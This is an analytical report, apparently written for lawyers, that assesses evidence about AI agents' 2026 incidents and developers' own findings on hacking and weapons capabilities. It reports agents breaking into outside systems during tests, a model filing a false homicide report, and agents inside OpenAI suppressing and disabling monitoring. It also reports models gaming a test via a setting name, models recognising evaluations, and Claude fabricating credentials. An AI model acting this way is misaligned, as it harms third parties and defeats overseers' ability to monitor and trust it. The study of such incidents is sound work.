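The July review covered only hacking tests, so it was not a full count of what Anthropic's agents had done. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, according to Infobae, which cites The Hill. Infobae also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. These cases involve less technical skill than the break-ins, but a false homicide report can send armed police to someone's door.

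### Meta, Google, the Medicare portal and the UK's tests

Meta and Google models also breached outside systems in tests run with Irregular, so the problem extends beyond two developers. But a state should be careful about counting these cases as independent evidence. If one contractor's set-up contributed to several breaches, those breaches reflect that set-up more than the number of companies suggests.

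In October, a parliamentary hearing in Australia covered a case involving the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Hearings put witnesses on the public record, but legislators rarely have the technical access that METR's researchers had.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across 122 runs on the live internet. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's review found breaches in about one run in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in, and most of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have come near a real system.

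Both figures come from a known number of attempts. But each applies to a particular set of models, tasks and instructions, so neither shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

The cases above were accidents in tests, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported deliberate misuse. It said a group, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of key decisions. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

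Security researchers mostly questioned how much the AI had contributed. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that defenders normally use to check a report like this against their own logs. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had sometimes made up credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, which gave sceptics some support.

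Anthropic's incentives in reporting the espionage campaign also differed from its incentives in disclosing the July breaches. The espionage report showed the company catching a foreign intelligence operation with a product it sells as highly capable, whereas the July disclosure only embarrassed it. A state could reasonably cite the campaign as evidence that skilled attackers use AI agents, but the 80% to 90% figure needs independent support before a lawyer relies on it.

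### What official inquiries have found

Government investigators could settle many of these questions because they can demand documents. By late November 2026, though, the American inquiries had mainly produced demands and allegations.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Infobae reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The agency had announced no formal action by 4 November, according to Infobae. The inquiry also covers METR, which produced the best outside evidence, but this does not imply that METR did anything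 wrong.

A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has also ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. If the companies comply, the federal government may soon know about many more incidents than the public does.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint he filed against OpenAI on 16 November, but the complaint also shows how little the state had been able to learn. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

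The complaint also cites later disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI's report confirms this, the conduct would be closer than the Hugging Face attack to the kind of deception that SB 53 makes reportable.

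Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that she declined to name the banks or the other companies. An investigation is not a charge, and a state should not cite this as an incident until a bank or a court filing confirms one.

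CyberScoop reports that METR and similar groups testified to Congress about the weaknesses behind these incidents, saying that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, in which four popular chatbots gave information that could help someone plan an attack. This test is evidence about what chatbots will reveal rather than about agents breaking into systems.

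### How the test conditions limit the evidence

In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, the developers had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect their public products, to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic's ran without its usual filters and monitoring, but with the models' safety training still in place. Both companies say their public safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour, which is plausible but remains their own prediction.

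A company could therefore argue that the incidents are weak evidence about the models customers use. This is a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT or Claude is likely to attack a stranger's server. But Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the model was on sale, so the argument is weaker against a law like SB 53, which also requires developers to assess the risks of using models internally.

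The errors in the test environments also make it hard to tell how Anthropic's models would behave if they were told that they were online, because they had false information about where they were. False information does not explain how OpenAI's agents got out, since they exploited a flaw. The Hugging Face attack is therefore better evidence that agents can defeat containment, while Anthropic's breaches are better evidence that developers can fail to contain them.

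The table ranks the best-documented cases, and the Arizona claim, from the strongest proof to the weakest.

| Event | Proof | Actual harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Victim's disclosure, OpenAI's admission and an outside investigation | Stolen credentials and code, access to five customer datasets, cost of rebuilding machines | Hugging Face's response; many agents' runs had also ended |
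| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package, 2026 | Anthropic's account, with possible confirmation from the registry's records | Code ran on 15 systems; break-in at a security company | The registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company, 2026 | Anthropic's account, after a review with Irregular | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data | No known intervention; Anthropic found it later |
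| Anthropic research model attacks a company, 2026 | Anthropic's account, after a review with Irregular | One compromised application | The model stopped by itself |
| State-linked espionage using Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic's account; researchers doubt how much the AI did | Break-ins at a small number of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Alleged infiltration of banks, 2026 | Arizona's announcement of an investigation | None confirmed | Unknown |

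## What have developers found about their own models' dangerous capabilities?

The 2026 incidents revealed some of the agents' abilities by accident, but developers also test for dangerous abilities and publish the main results in system cards. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI believed that its best public model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Anthropic had concluded that its top models could help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

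The conclusion about hacking is better supported than the conclusion about weapons. OpenAI had its model attack real software in a laboratory, and the attacks worked. The evidence on weapons comes mostly from written tests, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. In the largest public trial of AI help for laboratory novices, people who used AI did no better on the main measure than people who used the internet.

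### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that "OpenAI found its model dangerous" could refer to any of four kinds of statement by the company, each committing it to something different.

A measured result is a score on a particular test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, the firm that also built Anthropic's hacking exercises, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The claim covers only those challenges and test conditions.

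A threshold finding is a developer's conclusion that a model has reached a level of ability the developer defined in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two such levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It had never placed a model at that level before.

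A precautionary designation means that the developer applies the safeguards for a threshold without finding that the model has crossed it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote of Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This was a much weaker claim than the finding on 1 September.

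An overall risk judgement estimates how likely harm is, given the model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic judges that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, so the judgement does not cover a criminal who uses Claude to make a weapon. The judgement is therefore consistent with Anthropic treating Opus 5.5, in the same document, as able to help with known weapons.

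Developers do not always keep these statements apart. In the overview of its capability tests, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later, it concludes only that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory studies may eventually change this. Anthropic judged in early September that Claude Mythos 5.1 "has" the lower of its two weapons capabilities, then wrote three weeks later that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having it. A lawyer who quoted only OpenAI's overview would claim more than the company's detailed account supports.

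### How OpenAI assessed Astra's biology skills

A capability assessment starts with a threat model, a theory of who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices who want to create a known severe threat. The company thinks the main thing stopping them is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the know-how that scientists rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. If that is wrong, high scores on tests of this skill would be weak evidence of danger.

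The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the missing skill. It also tries to get the best performance from the model by giving it better instructions, software tools and more time, which researchers call elicitation. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because others might find better ways to use it.

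OpenAI then compares the scores with those of human experts. The table lists its four tests for the High threshold. On three of them, the bar is roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of the others. On the test of unwritten know-how, the bar is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
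|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column matters because Astra refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts those refusals as successes because a model might know an answer it will not give. Astra passes three of the four thresholds with this adjustment, but only two on its actual answers. The adjustment makes sense for deciding which safeguards to install, because it avoids underestimating the model, but it is weaker evidence of what Astra can do. OpenAI itself calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound.

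Two of the tests may also have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. No formula combines the four results, so the company's own staff make the final judgement.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job without people. Astra fell short on all four current tests for this. In one, Astra had to predict how single changes to a human protein affect its function. It scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the 0.60 threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes that doing so was difficult.

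Badly built tests can also mislead. OpenAI retired one protein design test partly because some trial versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers each puzzle had from the name of a setting in the test software.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own tests of Astra before release. Astra's scores of about 58% on two versions of the virology test were the highest SecureBio had recorded. It did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, and worse on another biology test, with 61.6% compared with 67.6%. SecureBio's results therefore support the claim that Astra is very good at virology questions, but not that it is better than its predecessor in every area.

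### The case for calling Astra "Critical" in hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means that the makers have added protections that make flaws difficult to exploit.

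Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

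The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's attempts to have Astra break into widely used software. Its specialists gave the model a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The specialists later realised that the copy it attacked lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took under 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

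Irregular's results fit the Critical label less well. Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both sets of results could be right, because the targets, the time allowed and the number of agents may have differed. Outsiders cannot easily check this because OpenAI is withholding the product names until the makers have had time to fix the flaws.

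A challenger could therefore argue that OpenAI's finding goes further than its tests support. The company tested Astra on only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, which is a small basis for a claim about "many" critical systems. The argument is weaker against the second condition, which does not require many systems, though OpenAI does not specify which condition it thinks Astra met. Neither point casts much doubt on the narrower claim that Astra can break into some well-protected software by itself. The makers of the affected software could confirm that claim, because OpenAI reported the flaws to them.

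### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the company judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and held this judgement "with some uncertainty". (Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Fable has stricter safeguards for the general public.)

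The CB-1 finding would help a state most because it nearly matches one of the ways SB 53 says a model could cause a catastrophe, by giving expert-level help with a weapon. The state would still have to show that the help goes beyond what a person could find in public sources.

Anthropic's case that its models fall short of CB-2 rests heavily on expert exercises. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare-earth elements. Graders then scored their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main results:

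- The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 did.
- No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and relied on studies that were only loosely relevant.

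Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new system card in detail, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic did not explain what higher numbers would have crossed the threshold, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes". That is too dismissive, since some of the evidence is quite informative. Still, the lack of a stated number is a real weakness for a court, because it lets the company decide after seeing the results whether the model crossed the threshold.

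Several of Anthropic's verdicts also depend on earlier ones. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic therefore published no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8. This avoids duplicated work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the newer one.

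Anthropic reports hacking tests separately from its weapons thresholds, and its summaries include no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical finding. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published security flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The two companies use different tests and thresholds, so the lack of a Critical label is not evidence that Anthropic's models are worse at hacking than Astra.

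### Why Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in August 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), published on 24 July, still described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. By September the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests, which include the three breaches it announced on 30 July. Because real-world incidents changed a developer's formal assessment here, a state has some support for treating incidents and developers' own findings as connected evidence.

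Both companies now test for the behaviour that caused the July incidents. OpenAI placed tempting targets around its hardest hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Help Net Security describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

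These are large improvements, but the numbers may make the newer models look better than they are. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere.

A judgement about overall risk also depends on whether the safeguards are working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic downgraded its February risk verdict in August, although the model's abilities had not changed. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. In May, Anthropic had explicitly tied its risk judgement for Opus 4.8 to its safeguards, writing that catastrophic risks from releasing the model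 remained low "given our current mitigations".

A company that challenges a safety law will probably quote developers' descriptions of the risk as "low". The state's best reply is that this assessment depends on safeguards working, and that laws like SB 53 exist partly to make companies document whether they work.

### The UK's simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some of the best outside evidence on models' hacking abilities. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from an initial search for weaknesses to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In later tests, it succeeded in 6 of 10.

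The rise from 3 to 6 successes could easily be chance, since each round had only ten attempts. It matters more that the model finished at all, because one success is enough to show that it has the ability.

AISI built the network without active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result shows that the model can complete a long attack on a poorly defended network, but not that it could succeed against a company whose security staff are watching. Because AISI is a government body, a state can cite the test without relying on a developer's word. The test supports OpenAI's findings only indirectly, because it used a different company's model and a simulated target.

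### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that written tests of AI models leave out hands-on skill and do not show whether a beginner can get expert answers out of a model and apply them. To find out, they ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They assigned one group to use AI models and the other to use the internet, and asked both to attempt a series of tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from genetic material. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

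The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core steps of the whole process. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times (a large increase).

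This trial is the closest available match to the question that SB 53 asks, because it compares AI with publicly available information. A company challenging the law would probably cite it, and the result is a real problem for anyone who claims that 2025 chatbots turned beginners into competent virologists. But it has limits that a court ought to hear about:

- With so few people finishing in either group, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.
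- The participants were novices, so the result says little about how much AI helps a trained biologist, which is the concern behind CB-2.
- The researchers tested models from mid-2025. Astra and Mythos 5.1 came out more than a year later, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared.

### Why findings and trials fall out of step

A developer has to choose safeguards before it releases a model, but a laboratory trial takes months to run and longer to publish. OpenAI had to choose them for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while Hong and colleagues were still running their trial. It also considered missing safeguards, which might help someone build a weapon, much worse than unnecessary ones, which annoy some biologists. A careful company will therefore often designate a model as dangerous before it has proof. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections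 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons.

This caution makes a designation weaker evidence that the danger exists, because the company would have issued it even if the danger had only a fairly modest probability. OpenAI's biology designation has stayed precautionary for more than a year. But its hacking designation for Astra became a finding within weeks, because OpenAI could test in a laboratory whether the dangerous act worked.

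A null result becomes less informative about the products on sale as developers release stronger models. They had done so by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, and they have released more since. The trial remains good evidence about the models it tested. A challenger who uses it to show that current models are harmless is making a prediction, as is a state that relies on a precautionary designation. A new trial with 2026 models and many more participants would do more than any system card to settle the question.

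### Who decides where the thresholds are

Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. These reports go beyond the capability tests in its system cards.

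The definitions have kept changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new chemical and biological weapons, the subject of CB-2. When Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, it applied a definition it had revised since its previous Risk Report. Two verdicts of "not CB-2" from different months may therefore not mean the same thing. The change is not a sign of bad faith, since a revision can make a threshold stricter, looser or clearer.

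Small differences in a threshold matter most when a model is close to it. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not then confidently rule out the doubling for Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, which leaves a gap in his argument that he partly acknowledges. Anthropic still decided for itself whether its model had crossed the threshold.

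OpenAI has also retired the hacking tests it used for the High level because models now do too well on them, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds of its new biology tests as it learns more. A lawyer who cites any of these findings should attach the definition in force when the finding was made, along with the test results behind it. Otherwise the other side can point to a later definition and argue that the company has abandoned the finding.

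## How far can a developer's account of its own danger be trusted?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and decide what the results mean, so a court will want to know whether they have reasons to exaggerate or understate the danger. They have reasons to do both. A company gains little from inventing a test result that others can check or a break-in that embarrasses it, but it can much more easily slant a general warning about the future or a verdict that the overall risk is low.

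### Why a company might overstate the danger

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Saying that a model can break into a hardened browser also makes it sound worth paying for. People Matters, a business news site, says AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways the company's main selling point.

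David Sacks, an investor and prominent supporter of faster AI development, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). One version of this charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would keep out competitors, but SB 53 would be a poor tool for that because its main duties apply only to the largest developers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic of opposing independent regulators and enforcement before harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight.

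A company may also overstate danger to protect itself from later blame. Warning of a disaster that never happens does it little harm, but if it fails to warn of one that does, plaintiffs will cite its silence. This motive probably explains more of the cautious language in system cards than marketing does.

The theory that developers' warnings are marketing faced its hardest test in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that this was not a stunt, because no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's staff to say they have no plan for controlling its product. That argument is persuasive for this episode,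 but the article also accepts that five years of warnings had helped Anthropic's brand.

Other sceptics think that the companies are wrong. President Trump has called the fears "a hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a "distraction", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports. Huang has an interest too, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and then carries it out, and that millions of programmers use such agents without fearing that they will go rogue. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute his doubts about extinction, but it shows that such agents can do alarming things.

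### Why a company might understate it

The simplest reason to understate danger is to release a model on time. Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, as The New Republic notes. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accuses the company of warning in public about AI that builds its own successors while telling investors that the same work is its "competitive advantage". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it develops such AI.

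Companies also have lawsuits and investors to think about. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that "model misbehavior" gives small investors reason to doubt whether Anthropic can keep growing.

Some evidence suggests that developers' verdicts lean this way. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic made two notable corrections to its risk estimates, one over its switched-off bioweapon filters and one over misalignment, and both were upward. The company reported both itself, so neither shows that it had been dishonest, but they suggest that a court should treat a verdict of "low" as provisional.

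### What Anthropic told its investors

Before first selling shares to the American public, a company must file a Form S-1, which contains its prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its form publicly on 26 October 2026. The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in that part, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

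The length of the risk section in Anthropic's SEC filing proves little, because companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong. Its most quoted sentence says that "concerns have been raised", both inside and outside Anthropic, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, printed in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), adds that the danger arises if developers do not use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and is greatest if people misuse the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

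Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot". He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026) similarly argues, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing presents harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic.

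Hubinger's comments in September support this reading. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prospectus presents this as concerns that people have raised. Hubinger was speaking for himself, though, and added that the risk from current models is low.

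The filing also says that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* prints the full sentence, which warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack sufficient "capacity or expertise". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes only "sufficient capacity", which makes the warning sound like an estimate of enormous losses. Insurers have recently paid more than $100 billion a year for natural disasters, so a loss beyond the industry's capacity would be far larger than the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But insurers might lack expertise simply because AI is new. The sentence is therefore fair evidence that Anthropic considers very large losses possible, and weak evidence of how large or likely they are.

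### Why "could" admits less than it seems to

Securities law makes companies careful about what they put in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, and its directors and banks can escape liability only by showing that they investigated properly. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the rule that protects many forecasts in later filings.

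These rules punish a missing warning much more than an unnecessary one. Courts are also less willing to let investors sue over an optimistic forecast if the company printed specific warnings beside it. So a lawyer drafting a prospectus will include every danger, however unlikely, that someone could later accuse the company of hiding. A company that says something "could" happen is admitting little more than that it can't rule it out. If a state quotes such a sentence as an admission of danger, the other side will point this out.

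Statements about the past commit the company to more. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over filings that presented a security problem as a mere possibility when, according to the investors, it had already occurred. The same court allowed a similar suit against Facebook in 2023, and the Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a ruling. A company that writes "could" about something that has already happened therefore takes a legal risk, so it has good reason to say "have" where "have" is true. Anthropic's filing does so in several places:

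- Its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons.
- People "have" already circumvented its safeguards, and may do so again.
- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, one more than in the company's July account. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

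These statements would help a state much more than the sentence about humanity would. They resemble the system cards' findings, but Anthropic's directors and banks could be liable if the statements were false.

Press reports disagree about whether the filing describes past behavior or only a future risk, so a lawyer should quote the filing itself. Mills reports that, according to the filing, AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* says that the warning concerns only future systems.

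Anthropic's warnings don't seem to have put investors off. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, the first day of trading. A challenger could reasonably argue that people with money at stake did not believe the warnings about risks that would cost Anthropic billions. The argument is weak for extinction, because investors could not profit from betting against the shares if everyone died.

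### What does a 25% chance of disaster measure?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he meant outcomes that could destabilise society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse. Nolan gives his figure as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower event. Neither description matches SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident.

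Sam Altman's best-known remark about AI risk includes no numerical estimate. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking, but he had no AI product to promote yet, so marketing is a poor explanation for the remark. It shows little more than that the worry predates the business.

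The odds that executives give for an AI catastrophe are statements of belief. There is no record of past catastrophes to calculate them from, and the executives have not shown how they follow from their companies' tests. They are also almost impossible to check. Suppose one person gives a 25% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 1%. If the century passes safely, the first will have given that outcome a 75% chance and the second 99%. That favours the second by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1, so a hundred safe years would be weak evidence of who had judged better. Weather forecasts are easier to check because a forecaster makes hundreds of them, and anyone can count how often it rained after a forecast of 25%.

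Hubinger's estimate, above 10% within the decade, is more specific but has the same problem. State of AI calls it a considered guess and notes that some serious researchers put the number near zero. Coxon made a claim the article considers more testable, that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. It is only partly testable, because the claim could still be true even if things stayed under control through 2027. A Fortune (2026) reporter thought Coxon's confidence underscored the urgency of the situation but complained that he offered no "receipts".

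A state can still use such statements for the limited purpose of showing that people with inside access take the danger seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss the law as a response to science fiction. The statements would be much more useful if the executives broke the number into separate estimates, such as the chance that someone tries to use a model for an attack, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that the attack then works. A court could compare each estimate with evidence.

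### The developers that look hardest find the most

Anthropic found six break-ins because it reviewed 141,006 test runs. If two other developers' agents broke into real systems at the same rate, about one run in 23,500, a developer that checked 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding no break-ins, and one that checked no runs would find none. The public record would then probably show a problem at Anthropic alone, although all three companies had it.

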